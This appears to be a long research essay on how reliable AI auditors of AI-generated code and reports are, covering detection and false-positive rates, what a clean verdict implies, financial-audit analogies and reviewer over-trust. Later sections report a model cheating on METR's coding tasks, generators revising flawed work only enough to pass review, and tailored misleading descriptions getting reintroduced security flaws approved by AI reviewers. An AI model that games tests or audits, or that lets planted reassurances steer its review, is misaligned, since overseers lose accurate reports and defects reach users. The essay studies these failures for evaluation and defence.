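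*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) points out that two reviews by the same model also differ, so a comparison between vendors needs a same-model repeat as a baseline. In Song, which includes this baseline, two fresh Claude reviews shared 52% of their detected errors, while a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review shared 46%. This is some evidence that the two companies' models miss different errors, but they were still far from independent. An independent pair would have found about 64% of the errors, whereas the mixed pair found 56.7%.

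Another vendor's model can raise false alarms of its own. About 9% of the false positives from the GPT and Gemini reviewers seemed to reflect gaps in their knowledge, mostly claims that a feature or tool in the work didn't exist. Song sorted these by keyword, and nobody checked the result. The pairing that reached 56.7% was among the best of the available runs, and the lowest mixed pair reached 44.7%.

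Which model writes the code and which reviews it can matter more than the combination of models used. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems and then review the solutions without running them. The reviewer returned a final program, either the original or a corrected version.

| Who wrote the program | Passed without review | Passed after Claude's review | Passed after GPT-5.5's review |
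|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, 13 that had worked stopped working and only 3 that had failed were fixed. Claude's review of its own programs neither helped nor hurt. A rule requiring a reviewer from another vendor would therefore have required the worst choice for Claude's programs. These figures come from one pass over fairly small problems, but they suggest checking whether a reviewer is good enough at the task before considering which vendor made the reviewer.

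CrossAudit's vendor rule assumes a conflict of interest, so it matters whether models favour their own work. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had models choose between their own answer and another model's on questions with known answers. Strong models preferred their own answers mostly because those answers were right. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own in 86% of mathematics cases, and the larger models did so in roughly 50% to 75% of code cases. Longer reasoning before the verdict made this error less frequent.

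Newer work makes it look less likely that models simply favour their own output. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own code over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but Gemini also chose Claude's code 63% of the time, and DeepSeek did so 64% of the time. Much of the difference came from a preference for documented code, and Claude's preference was no longer significant after the researchers standardised the style. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports little sign of the bias when models revised their own drafts. Results still vary by task, and *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites one study in which judges gave related models an extra 3.4 to 8.4 points.

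An auditor from the same model family as the generator may misunderstand the task in the same way and accept the same mistaken reasoning, even if it has no bias toward its own work. This is a better reason to avoid such an auditor than the risk of bias.

### How serious must a finding be?

Dong's comparison between vendors shows a large difference under CrossAudit's normal rule, which counts a program as flagged only if the auditor grades a finding as blocking. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from the generator's vendor, flagged 4 of the 110 defective programs in eight readings, while GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 33. Sonnet also flagged fewer correct programs, 5 of 150 against Terra's 24.

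Dong then recounted the same saved reviews with advisory findings included. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 59.1% of the defective programs and 34.0% of the correct ones, while GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 34.5% and 19.3%. Claude had commented on far more of the defective programs but rarely graded its comments as blocking. A team that saw only the 4 out of 110 might replace the model, even though changing the severity rule would have a much larger effect.

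Another flaw in the comparison is that CrossAudit set Claude's *temperature*, which controls how much randomness goes into its answers, to zero but couldn't do the same for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude therefore gave almost the same review every time, and its detection rate rose by only 3.0 points over eight readings, compared with 19.3 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The gap between them grew from 10.1 points after one reading to 26.4 after eight.

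Teams can also ask for many findings but show people only the most serious. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) proposes this for pull requests, after finding that the top five comments from Claude Opus 5 covered 71.9% of the known bugs. Showing only five comments limits how much a developer has to read, but any of the five could still be wrong, and all of them might be if the change has no bugs.

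### One more sentence of instructions

Changing the rulebook made a larger difference than most of the extra readings. Dong added one instruction telling the auditor to "find what the visible tests do not cover". With eight readings, this raised GPT-5.6 Terra's detection rate on the 110 defective programs from 30.0% to 60.9%, and its false-positive rate from 16.0% to 36.7%. The twenty pooled readings had about the same false-positive rate but detected only 48.2%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the instruction may not be better than the extra models, but it needs eight readings instead of twenty.

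The instruction also raised detection on Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 20.9 points with four readings, and false positives rose by 8.0 points. However, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can make models reject more correct code and give persuasive but unfaithful reasons for it.

An auditor can flag a defective program without identifying the actual defect. Dong kept the full text of one reading done without the added instruction. It flagged 9 of the 110 defective programs, and two AI raters judged that between 5 and 7 of these findings described the actual failure. The added instruction clearly produces more flags, but it may not produce better programs. In a separate test, programs revised once under the instruction passed the hidden tests 5.4 points more often than those revised under the normal rulebook, with a confidence interval from −0.9 to 12.1.

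Some of the false positives may have been real defects that the hidden tests missed, but there is little sign that most were. When Dong reread the 150 correct programs to check this, the auditor flagged 20. For each one, another model extracted any specific inputs that the findings mentioned, and Dong ran the program and the benchmark's reference solution on them. Their outputs differed for 2 of the 20 programs and matched for 9. For the other 9, the findings gave no usable input.

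### A clearer task on scientific code

The instructions can also cause false alarms by describing the wrong job. Dong's second code study used the SciCode research problems, which are divided into steps with separate tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the programs, and GPT-5.6 Terra audited 81 defective and 150 correct ones eight times each, this time without seeing any tests.

At first, the task text opened with the whole research problem, although each program was supposed to do only one step. The auditor flagged 87.7% of the defective programs but also 68.7% of the correct ones. It flagged some of the correct ones because they did only their own step and didn't solve the whole problem. Dong then rewrote the text to name the step's function as the work to be checked and moved the full problem to the end as background, without changing the programs.

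| Task given to the auditor | Readings | Defective programs flagged (95% interval) | Correct programs flagged (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | 8 | 87.7% (72.7–98.6%) | 68.7% (56.6–79.7%) |
| One step | 8 | 72.8% (59.3–87.3%) | 36.0% (26.4–45.6%) |
| One step | 1 | 61.7% (47.9–75.9%) | 19.8% (12.9–27.2%) |

The drop in false positives is clear, but the drop in detection is less certain because one of Dong's two statistical methods did not rule out chance. If both estimates are right, the new wording would lead to 15 more missed defects and 294 fewer false alarms in a batch of 1,000 programs with 100 defective ones. The new wording is therefore better unless a missed defect is at least about 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, which is sometimes the case.

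Repeated reading also had a worse trade-off here than on the short exercises. Going from one reading to eight under the new wording raised detection by 11 points and false positives by 16. On the exercises, the same increase had raised detection by 19 points and false positives by about 11 or 12. A team can't assume that the number of readings that suited one kind of work will suit another.

Auditing with the same model that generated the programs didn't help. Under the new wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged about 26% of the defective programs and 18.0% of the correct ones, so its flags did little to distinguish them. This could be because it repeated the misinterpretations it made when generating the programs, or because it is a smaller model than GPT-5.6 Terra.

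### Errors that the specification never settled

The auditor may have had no way to catch some of the defects that no reading flagged. Suppose an exercise asks for a function that returns the most common word in a list but doesn't say what to do about a tie. The program returns the tied word that comes first in the alphabet, and the hidden test expects the one that appears first in the list. The program fails the test, but an auditor who has only the description can't know which answer is right.

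The twenty pooled readings left 57 defective programs on the short exercises unflagged. Two AI raters judged that for 44 of these (77%), the description didn't determine the answer the hidden test expected. An earlier classification had attributed 46 of the 57 to unusual inputs that the visible tests hadn't tried. The conclusion changed when Dong changed the questions, the definitions and the raters, so the 77% depends heavily on those choices.

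The raters weren't neutral either. One was the Claude agent that ran the studies, wrote the rating rules and had access to the earlier labels. The other was GPT-6 Astra, one of the auditors that had missed these defects. A third model, given a slightly different question, labelled 38 of the 57 as unsettled, but when it was given 11 programs twice, it gave the same label both times for only 7. No human rated any of the 57. The best outside support comes from researchers who had independently listed 12 of the exercises as badly specified. Of these, 11 were among Dong's defective programs, and the two original raters had called 9 of them unsettled.

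Unsettled descriptions don't explain every miss. The third model also gave that label to 23 of 53 defective programs that the auditor had caught. Dong tried adding a missing rule to the descriptions of 32 programs that the auditor had missed. A model that could see the failing inputs but not the right answers wrote the rules, and for 23 programs its rule contradicted the hidden tests. The auditor diagnosed the other 9 programs but none of these 23. Those 9 came from only five exercises, so the result isn't statistically significant when analyzed by exercise instead of by program.

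If the raters are broadly right, better auditors would improve results on this material only to a limited extent. When a description is unsettled, an auditor could still usefully ask what should happen in a tie instead of guessing. The scoring can't record that question, because it only records whether a program gets a blocking finding.

### What must accompany a detection rate

Dong's results on the short exercises show how much the detection rate can vary on the same 110 programs. The last column is calculated from the two rates, assuming that 10% of the programs in a batch are defective.

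| Auditor | Readings | What counts as a flag | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | Blocking finding | 3.6% | 3.3% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | Any finding | 59.1% | 34.0% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1 | Blocking finding | 10.7% | About 4.5% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8 | Blocking finding | 30.0% | 16.0% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, extra instruction | 8 | Blocking finding | 60.9% | 36.7% | 16% |
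| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | 4 | Blocking finding | 32.7% | 10.7% | 25% |
| Three models pooled | 20 | Blocking finding | 48.2% | 36.0% | 13% |

Only GPT-6 Astra seems to improve on GPT-5.6 Terra's eight readings in both detection rate and false alarms, but Dong's paired comparisons don't establish both improvements at once. GPT-6 Astra also reviewed the reports behind the paper, so it was partly checking its own results.

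The exact percentages shouldn't be applied to a company's code. One author directed the studies, one model wrote all the programs, and the programs were small enough to read in a minute. A change to a large codebase has no hidden test suite that defines the right answer, and its defects may depend on files that the auditor never opens. The public exercises are also old enough that the models may have seen them in training.

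Both rates need to be reported regardless of those details. A flag multiplies the odds that a program is defective by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. The first version of the scientific-code audit had a detection rate of 87.7% and a false-positive rate of 68.7%, so this ratio is 1.28. If 10% of programs are defective, a flag from that audit raises the probability of a defect to only about 12%. A single reading with the clearer task detects only 61.7% of defective programs, but its flags raise the probability to 26%. Choosing between the two on detection rate alone would favor the first audit, even though its flags are barely informative.

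## What does a clean audit report tell you?

Someone usually rechecks work that an auditor flags, but work with a clean verdict goes out, so organisations rely more on clean verdicts than on flags. A clean verdict normally makes a defect less likely, but sometimes only slightly.

### From a pass to a probability

Call the base rate q, the detection rate r and the false-positive rate f. Defective items make up a share q of the batch, and the audit passes 1 − r of them. Sound items make up the other 1 − q, and the audit passes 1 − f of those. The chance that a passed item is defective is therefore

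q(1 − r) / [q(1 − r) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports are defective, a base rate of 10%, and the auditor has a detection rate of 30% and a false-positive rate of 16%. GPT-5.6 Terra had those two rates over eight readings of Dong's short exercises, but they are only illustrative here. The auditor flags 30 of the defective reports and passes 70. It flags 144 of the 900 sound reports and passes 756. Of the 826 reports that pass, 70 are defective, so a pass lowers the risk of a defect only from 10% to about 8.5%.

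The table repeats the calculation with a much better auditor and with better work, keeping the false-positive rate at 16%.

| Base rate | Detection rate | Reports passed, of 1,000 | Defective reports among them | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 826 | 70 | 8.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 766 | 10 | 1.3% |
| 1% | 30% | 839 | 7 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 90% | 833 | 1 | 0.1% |

With a base rate of 1%, 99% of reports are sound before the audit, so more than 99% of the reports that even the weak auditor passes are sound. A team that judges its auditor by how rarely passed work turns out to be wrong may therefore be crediting the auditor for the generator's accuracy.

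A pass multiplies the odds of a defect by (1 − r)/(1 − f), whatever the base rate. For the weak auditor, this is 0.70/0.84, or about 0.83. If r and f are equal, the ratio is 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds.

An audit's passes can be fairly useful even when its flags are nearly useless. In the first version of Dong's scientific-code audit, a flag raised a 10% risk only to 12%, but a pass would lower it to 4.2%, slightly better than the 5.0% after a single reading with the clearer task. But the first version would pass only 294 of 1,000 programs, compared with 760 for the single reading.

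The remaining risk also adds up when a product depends on many passed items. If 20 passed items each have an independent 8.5% chance of being defective, the chance that at least one is defective is 83%. Without any audit, it is 88%. The auditor with a 90% detection rate would lower it to 23%.

### A weak audit of everything, or a careful sample?

The share of all defects that an audit finds is its item coverage multiplied by its detection rate, if the items it examines are typical of the batch. The weak auditor reads all 1,000 reports and finds 100% × 30%, or 30 of the 100 defects. Suppose a careful person instead reads a random 200 reports, finds 90% of the defects in them and raises no false alarms, which is optimistic. That person finds 20% × 90%, or 18 of the 100 defects.

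The full audit finds more in this case, but it would find fewer if its detection rate were below 18%. One reading of Dong's exercises detected only 10.7%. The full audit may not save much human time either, because someone has to check its 174 flags to separate the 30 real defects from the 144 false alarms, and 174 is not much less than 200.

The careful sample is much better for estimating how many defects the batch contains. Finding 18 defects in 200 reports gives a rate of 9%, and dividing by the 90% detection rate gives 10%. The margin of error from sampling is about 4 percentage points. If the reader actually detected only 80% of defects, the expected estimate would be 8.9%, which is still close to 10%.

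It is tempting to use the weak auditor's flag count in the same way. The share of items flagged, p, is a mix of true and false flags:

p = qr + (1 − q)f

Solving for the base rate gives q = (p − f)/(r − f). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this estimator to Rogan and Gladen (1978). With 174 flags, the estimator gives (17.4% − 16%)/(30% − 16%) = 10%, which is correct.

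In practice the answer is very unstable. A batch with no defects would produce 160 flags on average, a batch with 100 defects 174, and a batch with 200 defects 188. Chance alone typically moves the count by about 12. A team that sees 174 flags therefore can't tell whether nearly all its reports are sound or a fifth are defective, even if it knows both of the auditor's rates exactly.

The team usually won't know these rates exactly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that they have to be estimated from cases with known answers. If the false-positive rate is 17% but the team believes it is 16%, the auditor flags 183 reports and the estimated base rate rises from 10% to 16%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that such errors matter more as the gap between r and f narrows. With a gap of only 14 points here, a one-point error in the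 flag rate moves the estimate by about seven points.

The sample doesn't show which of the 800 unread reports are defective. About 80 of them are, and the team will release those along with the rest unless it does something more. But the team at least knows roughly how large the problem is, while a team with 826 clean verdicts may think it has none.

### What financial auditors promise

Financial auditors have long worked from samples and have rules for drawing conclusions from them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of companies listed in the United States. In an example in the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, an auditor examines 50 of 1,000 items and finds them overstated by $3,000 in total. The auditor divides by the 5% sampled to project an overstatement of $60,000 across all 1,000, then compares the projection with the largest error the accounts could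 contain without being seriously misleading. A team auditing AI-written reports could set a tolerable defect rate in the same way. If it tolerated 5%, an estimate of 10% from the careful sample would be a reason to hold back the whole batch, including the reports nobody had read.

The same standard warns that an auditor can apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a material misstatement (one large enough to matter to someone using the accounts). The PCAOB has amended the paragraph containing this warning, effective 15 December 2026. Fieldguide, a software vendor, likewise says that the newer practice of testing every transaction by computer removes the risk of an unrepresentative sample but not the risk of overlooking an error.

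A clean opinion on a company's accounts promises *reasonable assurance* that they contain no material misstatement. The PCAOB's *AS 1000* defines this as "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance". It doesn't attach a percentage to "high". It requires the auditor to reduce *audit risk* to an appropriately low level, and the PCAOB's *AS 1101* describes what audit risk depends on:

- *Inherent risk* is how prone the accounts are to misstatement before any controls.
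- *Control risk* is the risk that the company's own controls fail to prevent or catch a misstatement.
- *Detection risk* is the risk that the auditor's procedures also miss it.

The standard doesn't give a formula, but textbooks usually multiply the three. In the example of the 1,000 reports, suppose the generator makes an error in 25% of drafts and its own tests miss 40% of those errors, so that 10% of the reports that reach the audit are defective. An auditor with a 30% detection rate has a detection risk of 70%, and 25% × 40% × 70% = 7%, which matches the 70 defective reports that pass out of 1,000. The earlier figure of 8.5% is higher because it is those 70 as a share of the 826 reports that passed.

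The analogy fails at detection risk. Under AS 1101, auditors assess how likely a misstatement is, decide how much detection risk they can accept, and gather evidence until they reach that level. Fieldguide calls detection risk the only part of the model that the auditor controls. To bring audit risk down to 1% for the 1,000 reports, the team would need a detection risk of 10%, or a detection rate of 90%. The team can't reach that rate just by auditing more. Even the twenty pooled readings in Dong's study missed more than half of the defective programs.

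Financial auditors' detection risk is partly a matter of judgement too, and these standards don't require them to test themselves on accounts with known errors. But an auditor who can't obtain enough evidence must decline to give an opinion or withdraw from the engagement. In CrossAudit, work can pass either because the auditor checked everything and found it sound or because the auditor couldn't follow the work well enough to object. A separate "could not determine" verdict, like the inconclusive results in the framework by Eigner and colleagues, would prevent some of the work the auditor couldn't follow from passing.

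### Errors outside the audit's reach

The detection rate in the formula is an average over all the defects in a test set, so it can hide a type of error that the audit never finds. Dong's deterministic checks on scientific results caught all 49 packages with inconsistent files but none of the 25 with consistent errors, an overall detection rate of 66% with no false positives. For a team with a base rate of 10% and the same mix of errors, a pass would lower the risk to 3.6%. If all the team's errors were consistent, the risk would still be 10% after a pass.

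The second team is realistic. When a script copies results from the log into the report, mismatches should be rare, and most of the remaining errors will probably be consistent.

Financial audits can have a similar blind spot. An auditor can write to a company's customers to confirm the debts in its books, but this doesn't reliably reveal debts the company left out. Writing to more of the listed customers doesn't help. The PCAOB's remedy is to start from a source that would include the missing items. For example, an auditor looking for unrecorded sales can start from shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears in the accounts. When an auditor compares a paper with its code, starting from the code serves the same purpose.

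A clean report is more useful if it lists the types of error the audit has been shown to detect. A reader worried about a type that isn't on the list should assume that the risk is as high as it was before the audit.

### Rates measured on other material

Nobody knows the detection rate for a new batch of work, so teams have to estimate it from a test on other work. In one of Dong's studies, GPT-5.6 Terra, using eight readings, blocked 90 of 92 programs with planted defects and 11 of the 92 original versions. Those rates would imply that a pass lowers a 10% risk of a defect to about 0.3%. On defects that Claude Haiku 4.5 had produced on its own, the same setup blocked 33 of 110, and a pass lowers the 10% risk only to 8.5%.

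The planted and natural defects came from different exercises, which could account for some or all of the gap, so this doesn't prove that planted defects are always easier to find. Another model could tell the two sets apart in 96.7% of the cases it answered, but Dong couldn't identify how it did so. Dong's procedure for selecting the planted defects also had faults. Still, a vendor could honestly report a 98% detection rate from such a test, and a customer who expected the same rate on ordinary work would be badly misled.

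In policy audits, a model's performance can rise or fall from one organisation to another. Saha and Shukla (2026), in *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment*, report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse at the second of their two organisations than at the first, while Mistral 7B, a much weaker model, improved its F1 score from 47.1% to 66.6%. The two policy collections were almost the same length, and Saha and Shukla suggest that differences in wording and structure affected the results. They advise organisations to test the system on their own policies before relying on it.

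Even a test on the right kind of material leaves some doubt. The 95% confidence intervals for Dong's exercises run from 20.0% to 40.7% for the detection rate and from 10.1% to 22.3% for the false-positive rate. With the highest detection rate and lowest false-positive rate in those ranges, a pass lowers a 10% risk to 6.8%. With the lowest detection rate and highest false-positive rate, the risk after a pass is 10.3%, so a pass gives no reassurance. Both rates are unlikely to be that bad together, but the data give little more than a rough idea of how much a pass lowers the risk. A later section covers how a team can estimate the detection rate on its own work.

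### Work revised or trained until it passes

The formula assumes that the auditor gives one verdict on each item and that the generator doesn't respond to that verdict. In practice, blocked work usually goes back for revision. Suppose the generator receives the 174 flagged reports and fixes 15 of the 30 that are defective. It changes the other 15 enough to pass the audit, but their defects remain. It also introduces defects into 7 of the 144 sound reports that the auditor flagged by mistake.

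All 1,000 reports now have a clean verdict, up from 826, but the number of defective reports has fallen only from 100 to 92. Because every report has passed, a pass no longer distinguishes one report from another, and the chance that a passed report is defective is the defect rate of the whole batch, 9.2%. A second audit by the same auditor would probably find few of the 92, since the revisions have mostly removed the defects it could detect.

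Dong's own research reports went through this kind of process and took between 3 and 21 rounds of review by GPT-6 Astra to pass. The round before the last always produced substantive findings. After one report passed in its sixth round, Dong resubmitted it unchanged, with a prompt intended to hide its conclusions from the reviewer. This time GPT-6 Astra made six new substantive findings, including that the report gave a count as 71 when the correct count from the data was 67.

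The attempt to hide the conclusions failed because the prompt pointed to files that contained them. Dong also ran no ordinary seventh round for comparison, so the new prompt may have made no difference. Either way, passing the sixth round did not mean the report was free of problems. Dong describes the reviews as "a filter of unknown recall" and considers them reliable for recalculating figures but unreliable for judging what the figures meant. An audit record is more informative if it gives the number of rounds and the findings from each, rather than only the final pass.

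Training can have a similar effect on a larger scale. If developers reward a model for passing a check, it may learn to do better work or merely to produce work that passes. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

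METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The estimated time horizon depended mainly on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
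|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest for the same model and tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it thinks the model is not far ahead of its competitors, which makes 270 hours hard to believe. The lowest estimate could also be too high, because it would count any undetected cheating as success. METR also thinks the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the study doesn't show that training was the only cause of the cheating. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

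METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see. If future models showed much less of it, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. A drop in flags is ambiguous in an ordinary audit too. At a false-positive rate of 16%, even 1,000 perfect reports would produce about 160 flags, so if a new version of the generator brings the count down from 174 to 100, fewer defects can't fully explain the drop. The auditor must also be flagging a smaller share of sound reports, and perhaps of defective ones too. The old detection and false-positive rates then no longer apply, and the team has to measure both again before it can say how reliable a pass is.

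## Do reviewers check less when they expect the work to be sound?

The number of errors a review finds depends partly on how hard the reviewer looks. A reviewer who expects sound work has a good reason to look less, because they will find no errors in a sound draft. Lijo's model of this reasoning gives the right amount of checking for a given error rate and the loss from misjudging that rate.

### How much checking is worthwhile?

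In Lijo's model, an AI produces a draft that contains an error with probability q, and a worker checks it for V minutes. If there is an error, the chance of finding it in that time is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. With κ = 5, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors and ten minutes finds 86%, so the second five minutes achieve less than the first. An error that the worker finds takes R minutes to fix. An error that escapes costs c minutes later, often at someone else's expense, and c is larger than R.

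Finding an error therefore saves c − R minutes. The first minute of checking has roughly a q/κ chance of finding one, so it is worth spending only if q(c − R)/κ is greater than 1. This gives a break-even error rate of

q† = κ/(c − R)

If the AI's error rate q is below q†, checking takes more time than it saves. Above q†, the best checking time is κ × ln(q/q†).

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so an escaped error takes ten hours to sort out. The break-even rate q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The best checking time is 15.8 minutes per draft if 20% of drafts contain an error, and 4.3 minutes if only 2% do. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. A better generator therefore speeds up the work, but it doesn't reduce the share of drafts that go out with an error until its own error rate drops below q†. Making errors easier to find, for instance by linking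 each figure to its source, lowers κ and so lets fewer errors through.

Now suppose the worker believes the AI's error rate is 1/m of its true value. The table gives the expected minutes per task from Lijo's formulas, with a true error rate of 20% and m = 10.

| | Worker who correctly believes 20% | Worker who believes 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Fixing errors found | 1.9 | 1.2 |
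| Cost of escaped errors | 5.1 | 50.8 |
| Total | 22.8 | 56.3 |

The over-trusting worker finishes about 12 minutes sooner and will look more productive to anyone who measures only working time. But the total is 33.5 minutes higher, because ten times as many errors escape. Lijo's general formula for this loss is κ(m − 1 − ln m), which here is 5 × (10 − 1 − 2.3). It holds when the true error rate is high enough for both workers to do some checking, which in this example means above 8.5%. A worker who makes the opposite mistake, believing that the AI errs ten times more often than it does, loses only 7 minutes per task.

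The model simplifies a lot by assuming that a draft has at most one error that matters, that the worker never raises a false alarm, and that every repair works. When Lijo tried other assumptions about how quickly people find errors, the exact formulas no longer held, but over-trust never made the worker slower or the work better.

### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer received short financial briefs with nine figures, covering revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. Each lookup showed it one line of one company's official filing, so checking every figure took nine lookups. In its prompt, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 10 hours. A full check therefore took 27 minutes, against 600 minutes for an escaped error, which makes checking every figure worthwhile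 when more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer broadly followed this arithmetic. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three quarters of its reviews, and at 10% or above it always checked all nine figures. It rarely checked only some of the figures, although a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 briefs with a true error rate of 30% but told it in the prompt that the rate was 3%. The reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups per brief than when it had the true rate, and it made none in 29 of the 40 reviews. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the prompt was accurate. Based on the time figures in the prompt, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused an expected 135 minutes of later work.

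The reviewer corrected an error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so it hadn't become more willing to accept bad figures. All the errors that escaped came from reviews that never looked at such a line.

In another version of the test, the prompt also included an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. This made little difference. The reviewer still made 7.0 fewer lookups than with the true rate, and errors got through in 17.5% of briefs. In 26 of the 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

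This experiment tested one model and no people. Lijo wrote the costs into the prompt, so the reviewer was largely following instructions, and someone setting up a real audit may not state any costs. The errors were also planted. When Lijo looked for natural ones, Claude Haiku 5.5 had made none in 140 briefs. A reviewer with no information about Haiku's record checked every figure in 20 of those briefs and corrected nothing. That process cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone. Less checking would have been right for these briefs, but a team could know that only after counting errors in enough drafts, which the next section covers.

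### Descriptions that reassure the reviewer

Code reviewers also get reassurance from the description that the author of a change writes to explain it. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) notes that tools such as CodeRabbit put these descriptions in the model's prompt along with the code.

Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, measured the effect of such wording. They gave six models 247 files with known security flaws and 250 files in which the developers had fixed them. With a neutral prompt, most of the models flagged nearly all the flawed files. When the prompt included a claim that the code was free of the flaw in question, detection fell by 7 to 94 percentage points, depending on the model. The smallest drop, for Claude Opus 4.5, was not statistically significant.

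The detection rates alone give the wrong impression of these models, as three of them show:

| Model | Flawed files flagged, neutral prompt | Fixed files flagged, neutral prompt | Flawed files flagged, "secure" prompt | Fixed files flagged, "secure" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 96.8% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 75.5% | 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 71.2% |

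GPT-4o-mini flagged almost everything when the wording was neutral and almost nothing when it was reassuring, whether or not the file had the flaw, so its flags were useless with either prompt. For the two Claude models, the reassurance reduced flags on fixed files more than it reduced detection, so a flag became slightly more informative. About a quarter of the fixed-file flags that Alexopoulos and colleagues examined correctly pointed to a different bug. The reassurance mostly changed how readily each model flagged files. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a similar finding from a study of eight models by Shahriar and colleagues. Cues about the author, the task or an earlier automated analysis mainly changed how readily the models flagged code, and had less effect on how well they told flawed code from sound code.

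A missed flaw can still do serious harm, and the code's author may want the reviewer to miss it. Alexopoulos and colleagues put 33 old security flaws back into private copies of 20 real projects and submitted the changes to Claude Code or CodeRabbit for review. Blunt assurances, such as a claim that an expert had written the code, did not help get the flaws approved and sometimes led the reviewer to treat the change as suspicious. But detailed arguments tailored to each change eventually got 32 of the 33 approved. When the researchers removed the descriptions and comments, the reviewers again detected the flaws that this text had led them to accept.

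Removing the misleading text therefore worked, whereas a warning about it in Lijo's experiment did not. The evidence is mixed, though, as *Trusting the Tool* also cites a test on 100 samples in which misleading code comments had no significant effect on the most advanced models.

Removing descriptions also removes information reviewers need about what a change is for. Cloudflare's AI reviewers already struggle when they lack the reasons behind a design. A team could have one reviewer look for security flaws without the description and another use the description to judge whether the change does its job. Audit systems may also create this kind of reassurance. CrossAudit puts the results of its deterministic checks in the auditor's prompt, and a list of passed checks could make the auditor less likely to flag the work.

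### People miss more errors when errors are rare

Researchers studied this problem in people long before language models existed. *Automation complacency* is the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it usually works. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output over other evidence. Naito traces the concern to Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation leaves people with the tasks that suit them least: watching a system that rarely fails and stepping in when it fails in an unfamiliar way.

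Dell'Acqua and colleagues' study of consultants, which Lijo re-analyses, shows the pattern over-trust would produce. The researchers chose a task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or checked little because a wrong answer in an experiment does little harm. Lijo points out that the published data can't distinguish these explanations.

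The best evidence that expectations affect detection comes from studies of people searching images for rare targets. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets people missed rose fourfold when the proportion of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. One cause is that people who rarely see a target habitually answer "nothing there" too quickly.

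Experts can also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of an urban hospital's screening service, spreading them over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in normal work than in the special session.

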